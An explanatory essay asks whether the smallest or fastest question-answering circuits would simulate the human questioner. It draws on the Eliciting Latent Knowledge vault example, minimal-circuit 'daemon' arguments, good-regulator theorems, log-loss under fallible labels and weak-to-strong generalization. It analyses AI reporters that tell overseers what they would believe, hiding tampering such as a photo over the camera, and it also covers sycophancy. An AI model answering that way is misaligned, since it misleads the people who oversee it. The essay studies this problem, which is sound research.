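# Do the smallest or fastest question-answering circuits simulate the questioner?

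## What would it mean for a circuit that answers questions to simulate the questioner?

People usually teach an artificial intelligence (AI) system to answer questions by collecting questions, writing down the answers, and adjusting the system until its outputs match those answers. The system could match them by working out what is true and reporting that, or by working out what the people who wrote the answers would say. Both procedures give the same outputs as long as those people are right. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, care about the cases where the people are wrong and the system holds information that would have corrected them.

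In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Paul Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a reasoner with aims of its own that performs well only while good performance serves those aims. He suspected not, because a smaller circuit could solve the problem without the reasoning about aims. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that for some tasks it could. Question answering is a more concrete case of the same problem. The smallest circuit might have no room for a model of the person asking, or it might include one because modelling the person takes fewer gates than finding the truth.

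### Circuits, size and accuracy

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its input bits are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. Because no wire leads back to an earlier gate, each gate acts only once per input. A given circuit therefore computes one fixed function on inputs of one fixed length.

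Suppose two door sensors each send one bit, and a circuit must determine whether the bits differ. Three gates are enough, not counting bit flips. An OR gate and an AND gate each read both sensors, and a second AND gate combines the OR gate's output with the flipped output of the first AND gate. If one sensor sends 1 and the other sends 0, the OR gate outputs 1 and the first AND gate outputs 0, which flips to 1, so the circuit outputs 1. If both sensors send 1, the first AND gate outputs 1, which flips to 0, so the circuit outputs 0.

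The size of a circuit is the number of gates in it. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, measure size both with and without counting NOT gates. If NOT gates aren't counted, the n-bit version of the sensor question (is the number of 1s odd?) needs exactly 3(n − 1) gates. The two-bit version therefore needs three, so no circuit for it is smaller than the one above.

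The minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that performs it at or above a stated accuracy threshold. A single OR gate answers the sensor question correctly on three of the four possible inputs, failing only when both sensors read 1. A threshold of 75% therefore shrinks the minimal circuit from three gates to one. So does a threshold of 100% if the labelled examples leave out the case of two 1s, because the OR gate then gets every example right and its error goes unnoticed until that case comes up.

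For a function this small, one can settle the question by hand. For anything like answering questions about a video, existing theory offers almost no help. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions need enormous circuits, but as Carmosino and colleagues recount, theorists still cannot rule out that every problem in NP (roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check) has circuits whose size grows only in proportion to the input. So no one is going to find the smallest question-answering circuit and inspect it. Instead, people argue about it by describing two designs and estimating which needs fewer gates. This method can show that a design is not minimal by finding a smaller one, but it can hardly ever prove that a design is minimal.

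Every gate in a circuit acts on every input, so a circuit's size also measures the total work it does. Hubinger uses minimal circuits as his model of the fastest programs. However, ranking the same answerers by size, running time or program length can give different orders.

### A vault, a camera and a reporter

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. An AI system runs a vault full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond. The person in charge, here called the guard, sees the vault only through a camera.

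The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one that leads to footage people would rate as good. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for the guard to follow. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), one of them lets a thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The footage looks perfect, so the search ranks that sequence as highly as one that stops the thief.

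The predictor, however, forecast the footage correctly, so something in its internal state almost certainly reflected the photograph. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output stage that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The whole answerer then has two parts, a world model (the predictor) and a step that turns the model's state into an answer (the reporter). The dispute about truth and imitation mostly concerns the reporter.

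Training the reporter takes labelled examples, and people can label examples reliably only when they understand what happened. So Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI system in control, whose plans people can follow and whose attempts at tampering, if any, are obvious. People watch each episode, answer questions about it, and adjust the reporter until its answers agree with theirs, hoping that it will also answer honestly about episodes nobody can follow.

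### One question, two reporters

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the guard each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, and learning the values of some variables changes the probabilities of the rest. The two nets may differ. The guard's net may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net may have a variable for every point in space that records what is there.

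The guard now asks: "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

A direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the point in space that holds the diamond, sets the guard's variable for the diamond's location to match, and reads the answer from that variable. If the diamond has left the building, the answer is "no", whatever the footage looks like.

The only things a human simulator takes from the predictor are the footage so far, the actions, and the forecast of the footage to come. It infers the likely state of the room from these as the guard would, using her net and her way of reasoning, and outputs the conclusion she would reach. If a convincing photograph covers the lens, that conclusion is "yes".

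| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft fails | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft succeeds in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft succeeds behind a photograph | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

Training consists of episodes like those in the top two rows, where the reporters give identical answers and so earn identical scores. The bottom row is the one people wanted a reporter for. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions, makes the same comparison with a pair of worlds that share one camera image: the simulator gives one answer to both, and the translator's answers differ. (The labels do not even have to be perfect for the top rows to look like this, although a mistaken label tips the balance towards the simulator.)

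Christiano (2021), in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts the guard's side of this in a formula:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question and ω is what the person has observed. Each s is a way the world might have gone, and O(s) is what she would have seen in that case. P(s | O(s) = ω) is her probability distribution over s after she rules out every possibility that conflicts with her observations. The function Answer turns that distribution into a reply, such as Christiano's example that a cat was in the room until recently but has probably left. He means an idealised person who doesn't make mistakes or run out of time.

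A human simulator computes the whole right-hand side of the formula. A direct translator also needs something like Answer, to determine what counts as "on the pedestal", but it gives that function probabilities drawn from the predictor's state instead of those the guard would infer from the pictures. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the direct translator as filling in what the human "should believe" and the human simulator as filling in what the human "would believe".

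Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. They use one anyway because they want a training method that works in the worst case, so any coherent case in which it fails counts against it, however unlikely. That is a fair way to test a method, but a thought experiment about a vault can't show how often trained networks end up in the bad case. Christiano and colleagues also consider only plain failures, where the reporter has the means to understand the question, its answer is clearly false, and the predictor's state contains the correct one. A false answer about whether a diamond has been swapped for a fake would qualify.

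The same pair goes by several names. Christiano had earlier called the truthful version the intended model or policy. He had used "instrumental" for any policy that answers well only because good answers earn a good training score, which includes the human simulator. The discussion under Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) abbreviates the two to f+ and f−. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten describes them plainly as "tell the truth" and "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth".

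### The asker and the labeller

So far the guard has both asked the questions and supplied the training answers, and "questioner" is a reasonable word for someone who does both. But different people can do these two jobs. If night guards label the training episodes and the diamond's owner later asks the questions, a human simulator gives the owner the night guards' opinion, because the training scores never depended on what the owner believes.

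Christiano and colleagues use this split as a possible remedy. They put a trusted person, the operator, at the vault's controls and have her try to fool a second person, the observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing, and concludes that all is well. If the operator labels the episode, a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

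On their account, the remedy fails because a reporter could simulate somebody more capable than the observer. It could reason as a very patient human would, checking all hundred weaknesses, and so agree with the operator every time, yet still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. This reporter would use human concepts but be more diligent than any human, so "simulating the questioner" may not involve simulating anybody in particular.

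### What "simulate" can mean

A small or fast question-answering circuit could simulate the questioner in three senses, all relevant to the choice between truth and imitation. It could give the same answers she would, run her reasoning internally, or look up her answer in a world model that already contains her.

A circuit that gives the same answers as the guard need not produce them the way she does. A table listing her reply to every possible question would match her without doing any reasoning, though Hubinger points out that such a table grows with the number of tasks, until computing the answers takes fewer resources than storing them. For a single narrow question, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, an even simpler circuit is enough. One that outputs "yes" whenever the footage shows a diamond agrees with the guard, even if the camera is filming a photograph, and it has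 no model of her. The direct translator also matches her on every question that she gets right.

In one sense, a circuit simulates the questioner if it runs the person's reasoning internally. Christiano and colleagues have this sense in mind when they describe the human simulator. ARC notes that such a reporter presumably contains a description of the human's model and does much of the same computation. Several contestants proposed to detect it by looking for that resemblance. ARC replied that a reporter could be a scrambled version of a human simulator, with the same outputs and a structure that no one can match to anything. Christiano had raised the same difficulty in 2018, observing that the parts of a computation can tangle together in extremely complex ways. So this sense is clear enough for a circuit whose design is known, but may be impossible to check for one produced by training.

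It also depends on the task. A commenter under Christiano's 2018 post described a minimal circuit whose task is to run any short program it receives for a fixed number of steps. If the program emulates a human mind, the circuit runs a human's reasoning, but that reasoning comes from the input, since nothing in the circuit's wiring is specific to people.

A reporter can look up the answer only if the predictor models people as well as rooms. Suppose the guard writes a log entry each evening, and the predictor already works out what she will write as part of its forecast. The reporter then only needs to copy that part of the predictor's state. This gives the guard's answer, including any errors, without the reporter doing any of her reasoning. Whether the network as a whole runs her reasoning depends on how the predictor makes that forecast. It might follow her inferences step by step, or it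 might use the rule that she writes "all well" whenever the picture looks normal.

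## Does answering well require a model of what the asker means, or of what the asker believes?

Even a direct translator needs some information about the guard. To tell her whether the diamond is "on the pedestal", it must represent which object she calls the diamond and whether a diamond in a locked case on the pedestal would count. In Christiano's formula from *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, the function Answer encodes what her words mean, and her opinions enter only through the probabilities that the function receives.

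Answering well requires a model of what the asker means. It may also require a model of what she believes, because people sometimes need to know a speaker's beliefs to work out her meaning.

### Working out what the asker meant

Someone asks, "Is the bank open?" She might mean the branch where she keeps her money, or a riverbank footpath that the council closes when the water is high. The Rational Speech Acts model, which grew out of work by the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman in 2012, treats this as a question about why a speaker would choose those words. In its simplest form it has three equations:

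L₀(m | u) ∝ fits(u, m) · P(m)

S₁(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u)

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) · P(m)

Here m is a meaning and u is a wording. P(m) is how likely the asker was to want that meaning before she spoke, and fits(u, m) is 1 if the words can carry the meaning and 0 if they can't. The sign ∝ means "scale the results so that they add up to 1". L₀ is a listener who takes words literally, S₁ is a speaker who wants that listener to understand her, and L₁ is a listener who reasons about such a speaker. (The full model adds a cost for long or awkward wordings and a setting for how strongly speakers favour clear ones.)

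Suppose an asker is equally likely to mean a bank branch or a riverside footpath. She can ask "Is the bank open?", which fits both meanings, or "Is the riverbank open?", which fits only the footpath. A literal listener who hears "bank" stays at 50-50. A speaker who means the branch always says "bank", since only that wording fits. A speaker who means the footpath weights each wording by the chance that the literal listener will understand it, which is 1 for "riverbank" and ½ for "bank", so she says "riverbank" two times in three and "bank" one time in three. A second listener, who reasons about these speakers, hears "bank" and weighs the branch at 1 × ½ and the footpath at ⅓ × ½. This listener gives the branch a 75% probability, because someone who meant the footpath would probably have said "riverbank".

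Context affects the result through P(m). If the asker is carrying a fishing rod and the footpath starts at 90%, the same steps lower it to 81%. If she is carrying a cheque and the branch starts at 90%, they raise it to 99%.

The model covers the asker's likely purposes, the wordings she could have used and her wish to be understood. It has no variable for whether she thinks the branch is open, so every number above would be the same whether she was sure it was open, sure it was closed or had no idea.

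A small circuit doesn't have to run these equations either. The rule "footpath if she has a fishing rod, branch otherwise" gives the same meaning as the equations in all three cases. Answering well requires the circuit's output to depend on her meaning in the right way, and a crude rule may be enough for that if the questions are narrow.

Sometimes, though, what she means depends on what she believes. Suppose the town has two branches and she knows of only one, on Mill Road. She means that branch when she says "the bank", and an answerer that ignored this might give her the hours of the other one. But once the answerer has settled which branch she means, it no longer needs to consider her beliefs, because they don't affect whether that branch is open.

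### Giving the asker a false belief

We could test this by holding the question's meaning and the facts fixed and changing only what the asker believes about the answer. For example, she might be asking about the Mill Road branch as it is now.

| The branch is | She believes it is | True answer | Answer she would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | No | Yes |
| Closed | Closed | No | No |
| Open | Open | Yes | Yes |
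| Open | Closed | Yes | No |

The true answer depends only on the branch's state, while the answer the asker would give depends only on her belief. An answerer whose output changes between the first two rows is using her belief to settle the question.

The same holds in the vault example. Suppose the guard, after watching normal-looking footage, would be 99% confident that the diamond is on the pedestal, while the predictor's state implies a probability of 1%. The human simulator then answers "yes" and the direct translator answers "no", even though both interpret her question the same way.

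Christiano and colleagues describe the translator as reporting what the human "should believe". The phrase refers to her variables, such as the diamond's location, with values that come from the predictor. She may never hold the resulting belief, and the translator doesn't have to predict whether she will.

A truthful answerer can still contain a model of the asker's mind. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021), Christiano points out that a truthful model has to link its model of the world to natural language, which naively means storing a huge number of facts about what words mean. The instrumental model avoids this because it already has a model of people and can infer from it how they use language. A truthful answerer could likewise use a detailed model of the guard to work out what she means by "on the pedestal", then check the predictor's state to see whether the diamond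 is there. Someone who found a simulated guard in this circuit would need to check what the circuit uses the simulation for before concluding that it repeats her mistakes.

### False presuppositions, vague words and the choice of wording

Some questions assume something false. "What time does the bank close today?" assumes that the bank is open today. If it's shut for a public holiday, a good reply is "It's closed all day." The answerer has to notice the assumption and check it against the facts. But the assumption is in the wording, so the answerer doesn't need to know whether the asker believes it. The correction is equally true whether the asker has forgotten the holiday or is a bank inspector testing the system. A human simulator that predicts the reply of somebody who has forgotten the holiday would say "five o'clock".

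Her beliefs do affect what else is useful to tell her. If she already knows about the holiday, mentioning it is a waste of time. An answerer that chooses which true things to mention will do better with a model of what she knows, even though her knowledge doesn't affect whether those things are true.

Vague words are harder because their meaning may be unsettled. If a bank's cash-machine lobby is unlocked on a Sunday but its counters are shut, whether the bank is "open" depends on whether the asker wants cash or a mortgage, so the answerer has to infer her purpose, as in the fishing-rod case. Sometimes inferring the purpose isn't enough. Christiano's example is whether someone called Alice is being blackmailed, where the facts may be borderline. He doesn't demand a correct "yes" or "no" there, but hopes the answerer will at least carry on a conversation that lets people judge for themselves.

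Christiano said that a system's report that no one entered the data centre would be wrong if an intruder had broken in and altered the surveillance logs. A commenter replied that "no one" can reasonably mean "no unauthorised person", so the report could be fine even if an engineer had walked in, and suspected that such ambiguities would blur the line between honest answers and imitation. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but argued that the distinction survives because everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or deceived, and imitating a deceived person is clearly different from answering honestly.

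I think he is right about the break-in, and the commenter is right that there will be other cases where nobody can say which side of the line an answer falls on. Ambiguity excuses an answer only if the answer is true on some reasonable reading. If the logs show an empty room but an intruder was in it, "no one entered" is false on every reading of "no one" that a security team would use.

Choosing how to phrase an answer also involves the labeller's way of thinking. "No", "It's shut for the holiday" and "Not until Tuesday, I'm afraid" can all be correct, but if training rewards an answerer for producing the labeller's exact text, it has to pick the one she wrote. Another commenter raised this with Christiano, arguing that predicting someone's wording takes a fairly good understanding of how they think. A truthful answerer that knows nothing about the labeller's habits will then lose points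 on true answers, while a human simulator will not, because it already models her.

Christiano agreed that something clever was needed. His proposal is to stop scoring answers by their match to the labeller's text, and to compare pairs of answers only where people are confident that one is better than the other. "No" and "It's shut for the holiday" would then tie, and "yes" would lose to both. With yes-or-no questions the difficulty disappears by itself, which is one reason to be careful about carrying conclusions over from one-bit circuits to systems that write prose. (Comparisons don't help when the labeller is confidently wrong, which is a separate problem.)

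### When answers follow what the asker says she believes

Language models often move their answers towards a view the user has expressed, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The natural way to measure it is a version of the test above, in which the experimenter asks a question plainly, asks it again with a remark such as "I'm fairly sure the answer is yes", and counts how often the answer moves towards the remark.

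A shift in the answer can be justified, because what people believe is evidence about the world. Suppose an answerer has no information about the Mill Road branch and starts at 50% that it is open. The asker says it is open, and people like her are right about such things 80% of the time. The answerer should now put 80% on "open" and can properly answer "yes". If the answerer has instead read the holiday notice and starts at 1%, the same remark should raise that to only about 4%, so the answer should stay "no". A count of changed answers that mixes these two situations is weak evidence of whether a model defers to the user. A shift is hard to defend on questions that the model answers correctly and confidently when nobody offers an opinion.

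When a model does defer to the asker, it may hardly need to model her, because she has stated her view in the question and agreeing with it takes no inference about how she reached it. Such agreement is closer to copying than to what the human simulator does in the vault example, where it has to infer from the footage what the guard would conclude.

The two failures can also occur separately. A reporter that simulates the night guards who labelled its training data would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test, because nothing the diamond's owner said would change its answers. A sycophancy test detects dependence on the asker's beliefs, but training on the labels may have made the reporter depend on someone else's.

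### What a proof that an answerer "must contain" a model would need

Several theorems appear to show that any system that performs well must contain a model of what it deals with. If one of them applied to question answering and the asker's beliefs, we could settle the question without inspecting any circuits.

The best-known is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They considered a system whose state s varies with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that picks a response r. Together, s and r determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes are as predictable as possible, meaning that their entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z) is minimal. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

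Suppose that, in one state, the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. If it always picked whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would become more predictable and their entropy would fall, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses to a given state lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator uses only one response per state, since using several has no benefit. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, which is all Conant and Ashby mean when they call it a model of the system.

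In the bank example, the state is "open" or "closed", the response is "yes" or "no", and the outcome is "right" or "wrong". An answerer that says "yes" when the branch is open and "no" when it is closed is an optimal regulator, and its "model" of the branch is a list of two correct answers. An answerer that is always wrong is equally optimal, because its outcome never varies either. A commenter under *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same complaint about a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with garbage, and a defender replied that "good" here only meant good at keeping outcomes regular. In the proof, "simplest" means free of pointless randomness and doesn't refer to the number of gates, so it doesn't help with small circuits.

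Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the regulator could take the same action in every state and its policy would still count as a model. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that just copies its input would also qualify. According to the survey of definitions in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

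People have nevertheless used the theorem to argue about minds. The same discussion mentions an argument by Frith and Metzinger that someone who avoids punishment is regulating society's behaviour and must therefore have a model of society's preferences. That may well be true of people, but the theorem can't show it, because a list of things not to do would satisfy the theorem.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that needs far weaker assumptions. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of good states indefinitely, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that update sensibly as inputs arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on which states the observer chose to call good. One observer might think a reporter's goal is to tell the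 truth, and another might think it is to agree with the guard. On training episodes where the guard is right, the reporter's behaviour fits both descriptions.

Wentworth's own repair comes closer to requiring a model in the ordinary sense. His regulator receives information in two rounds. It keeps a summary of the first round, then receives the second, which determines what decision it faces. If its decisions are optimal, the summary is as small as possible, and the second round can present enough different decision problems, then the summary must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's state given the first round.

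In the vault, the first round would be the evidence about the room and the second would be the guard's question. Suppose she only asks whether the diamond is there, and the reporter should say "yes" above 50%. The answer is then the same whether the evidence makes it 60% or 90% likely, so the summary can be the same in both cases. If she may also ask whether to accept a bet worth taking only if the diamond is more than 75% likely to be there, the summary has to differ between the two. With enough such questions, it must include the exact probability.

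The theorem has two limits when applied to small question-answering circuits. First, a circuit that receives the evidence and the question together need not summarise the evidence before it has the question. Second, the theorem gives a distribution over whatever the score depends on, so the summary must describe the room if the score depends on where the diamond is, and what the guard will say if the score depends on agreement with her. Anyone using the theorem to prove that an answerer models the guard must therefore assume that the training rewards agreement with her where she is wrong.

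Richens and colleagues prove something about behaviour. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and pursues goals that consist of sequences of up to n subgoals. It may fail, but its chance of success on every goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They show that anyone who can query the agent can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

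√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and at most 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001.

The method offers the agent a choice. Suppose a lever opens the vault door some unknown fraction of the time. The agent can press a left button and then try to have the door open at most k times in twenty pulls, or press a right button and try to have it open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome. The experimenter raises k until the agent switches from right to left. If it switches at about 7, the lever works roughly 35% of the time. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion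 to 1/√n.

This is a much stronger result than Conant and Ashby's, but "contain" here means only that someone else could reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't shown that the agent uses a model to plan, and their proof doesn't locate a model in any part of the agent. They also show that the result fails for agents that care only about the next state, which can be optimal even when their choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. An answerer that gives one reply and stops has no long sequence of subgoals, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it.

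*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and to environments they see only in part. The failure rate δ now has to be below one half, since an agent that may fail half the time could choose between the two buttons by flipping a coin and reveal nothing. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. Cifuentes then notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Similarly, an answerer in the vault that is scored on matching the labels of a guard who sees only the footage can do perfectly without knowing anything about the room that the footage doesn't show.

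None of these theorems yields a model of the asker's beliefs. If the answerer is truthful and the asker asks only about the bank, no theorem about the answerer's behaviour could yield one. Suppose two askers mean the same thing by "Is the bank open?" but disagree about the answer. A truthful answerer gives both the same reply to this and every other question about the bank. Any procedure that uses only those replies will therefore produce the same result for both askers, so it can't recover what either of them believes.

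The argument fails if the asker's beliefs are part of the subject matter. To answer "Does the guard think the diamond is safe?" truthfully, the answerer has to know what she thinks. The same goes for an agent whose goals include changing her mind, because it has to steer her beliefs. A theorem like that of Richens and colleagues could apply to such an agent, and would show that its behaviour encodes how her beliefs respond to its actions.

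## Why do labels from fallible people reward copying their mistakes?

Training can favour an answerer that models what people believe, even though an answerer can do well without modelling beliefs. The training score compares each output with a label, which records what some person thought was true. If the pedestal is empty but the guard mistakenly writes "yes", the output "yes" scores better than "no".

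Christiano and colleagues mostly leave bad labels out of their report. They expect choosing between a direct translator and a human simulator that score equally well to be the harder problem, and they think any training method that solved it would also tolerate a few bad labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist they cite, worries more about the labels, at least for very powerful systems. He argues that the best possible classifier of what a person marks as good "will always pass through" that person.

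### The lowest loss goes to the labeller's own answers

Suppose an answerer gives a probability to each possible answer, as language models do, and training scores it by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the label. Its loss is 0.014 bits if it gave the label 99%, 1 bit if it gave 50%, and 6.6 bits if it gave 1%.

Let x be everything the answerer receives, p(a | x) the probability that the labeller gives answer a to x, and q(a | x) the probability that the answerer gives to a. The expected loss on x is

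L(q) = −Σ p(a | x) log₂ q(a | x) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the labeller's answers, and no answerer can reduce it. D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) is the extra loss from getting the labeller's probabilities wrong. Since ln y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y, and both sets of probabilities add up to 1,

−D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) / ln 2 = (Σ q − Σ p) / ln 2 = 0

So D is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The answerer with the lowest expected loss therefore outputs exactly the distribution of the labeller's answers. The true answer is not in the formula, and it affects the best output only because the labeller usually writes it down.

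### Slips and predictable errors

Suppose two guards each mislabel 1% of episodes. The clumsy guard presses the wrong key at random. The dazzled guard errs only when the morning sun is on the lens, when she always mistakes an empty pedestal for a full one.

Nobody can foresee the clumsy guard's slips, so the best output for her labels puts 99% on the true answer and 1% on the false one. The expected loss per label is

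H(0.01) = 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.081 bits

A truthful answerer that hedges by this amount gets that score. So does a perfect simulation of the guard, because knowing how she thinks doesn't reveal when her finger will slip. Memorising the slips would gain an answerer almost nothing. Among 10,000 labels there are about 100 slips, and memorising them reduces the loss by about 808 bits. But a list of those slips takes about 803 bits to write down, and it doesn't help with the next 10,000 questions.

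The dazzled guard's labels, by contrast, favour a copyist, meaning an answerer that reproduces the labeller's answers, errors included. The human simulator is one example. A copyist can assign nearly 100% probability to every one of her labels and lose almost nothing, while a truthful answerer that assigns 99% to each of its answers still loses 0.081 bits per label on average.

Suppose the copyist needs 5,000 more bits of machinery than the truthful answerer, and training counts a bit of machinery the same as a bit of loss, as a preference for short programs does. Then the copyist's lower loss makes up for its extra machinery after 5,000 / 0.081, or about 62,000 labels, and its lead grows with every label after that.

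Many real errors fall between these two cases. Suppose a third guard mislabels 10% of sunlit episodes and no others. If 10% of all episodes are sunlit, 1% of her labels are wrong. An answerer that recognises sunlight can give the true answer 90% probability in sunlit episodes and 100% elsewhere, which cuts its average loss from 0.081 to 0.047 bits. It has learnt something about her reliability, but the answer it rates most likely is still the true one. On yes-or-no questions, that answer becomes false only if the labeller is wrong more than half the time on a group of questions that the answerer can pick out.

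Whether a person's mistake is predictable depends on what the predictor knows. Christiano's example is a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that is partly hidden, then misses it again when checking the video. If the predictor also misses the chair, a truthful answerer gives the same wrong number as the person, so its answer matches the label. Copying has an advantage only if the predictor has detected the chair and can also tell that people will overlook it. A better predictor can do both more often, so labels that were safe for training a weak system may reward copying in a stronger one.

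### How bad labels change the smallest qualifying circuit

If the dazzled guard labels the episodes, a circuit that always gives the true answer matches 99% of the labels, whatever its size. If the accuracy threshold is 99.5%, no truthful circuit qualifies, so any argument that the smallest qualifying circuit is truthful fails.

At thresholds below 99%, both truthful circuits and copyists can qualify, and size decides between them. The bad labels still give the copyist slightly more room to shrink, because circuits can save gates by getting hard questions wrong, and the copyist can miss more of them. At a threshold of 95%, a truthful circuit can get about 4% of the questions wrong, while a copyist can miss 5% of the labels. At 90% the limits are about 9% and 10%, and the difference probably matters much less than how many gates each design needs before these savings.

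The clumsy guard's slips also keep truthful circuits below 99.5% on the labelled questions, but they do the same to copyists. To reach 99.5%, either design needs a table of exceptions that covers at least half of the slips, and the table takes about the same number of gates in both. The table has no effect on new questions, so a truthful circuit with the table still gives true answers to them.

A circuit can also meet a threshold above 99% without simulating anybody. For the dazzled guard's labels, it could be a direct translator with an extra rule that outputs "yes" whenever the sun is on the lens. If the predictor already tracks the sun, the rule takes only a few gates. This circuit answers wrongly about thefts in sunlight but honestly about everything else, including a photograph taped over the lens at night. If the guard made hundreds of different predictable errors, however, the translator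 would need hundreds of such rules, and at some point a general model of how she reasons would be smaller. Whether the smallest circuit simulates her therefore depends on the variety of her errors as well as their frequency.

The log-loss result therefore determines what the best answerer outputs, but not its internal structure. It also covers only the kinds of input that appear in training, which may not include a photograph over the lens. It assumes enough labels and enough capacity to fit them. With only 10,000 labels, copying the dazzled guard saves about 808 bits, which is less than the 5,000 bits of machinery it requires.

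### Strong students of weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far networks go towards copying when labels are limited. They used a small language model as the supervisor, in place of the fallible person. They fine-tuned a larger student model from the GPT-4 family on the supervisor's labels and compared it with an identical model trained on correct labels. They then measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels 90%, and a student trained on the supervisor's labels 75%, the last student has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

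Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. The results were worst for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%.

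The students also copied errors. Burns and colleagues found that students often matched their supervisors' answers noticeably more often than those answers were correct. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student matches it on 80%, the student must be repeating errors on at least 10% of the questions. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment, which required correct labels to identify, raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data this kind of training should produce perfect imitation and recover none of the gap, as the log-loss result implies.

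Larger students repeated their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. They also added a term to the loss that rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer errors.

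Much of this may not carry over to human labellers, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Their student models had never learned to predict a small language model's mistakes. A future system trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so human errors may be among the easier things for it to fit.

### When students inherit errors

Theorists have since tried to work out which errors a student copies. An inequality from Charikar and colleagues (2024), which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates, links the student's improvement to its failure to match the labels:

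Error of student ≤ Error of teacher − (Misfit − ε)

Misfit is the student's disagreement with the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. If the teacher's error is 5, the misfit is 2 and ε is zero, the student's error is at most 3. A student that copies the labels perfectly has zero misfit, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that it will improve on the teacher. Random disagreement wouldn't help. Such analyses often assume that the student can represent the truth, in which case the part of the labels it fails to fit is mostly error. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work that guarantees improvement when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes.

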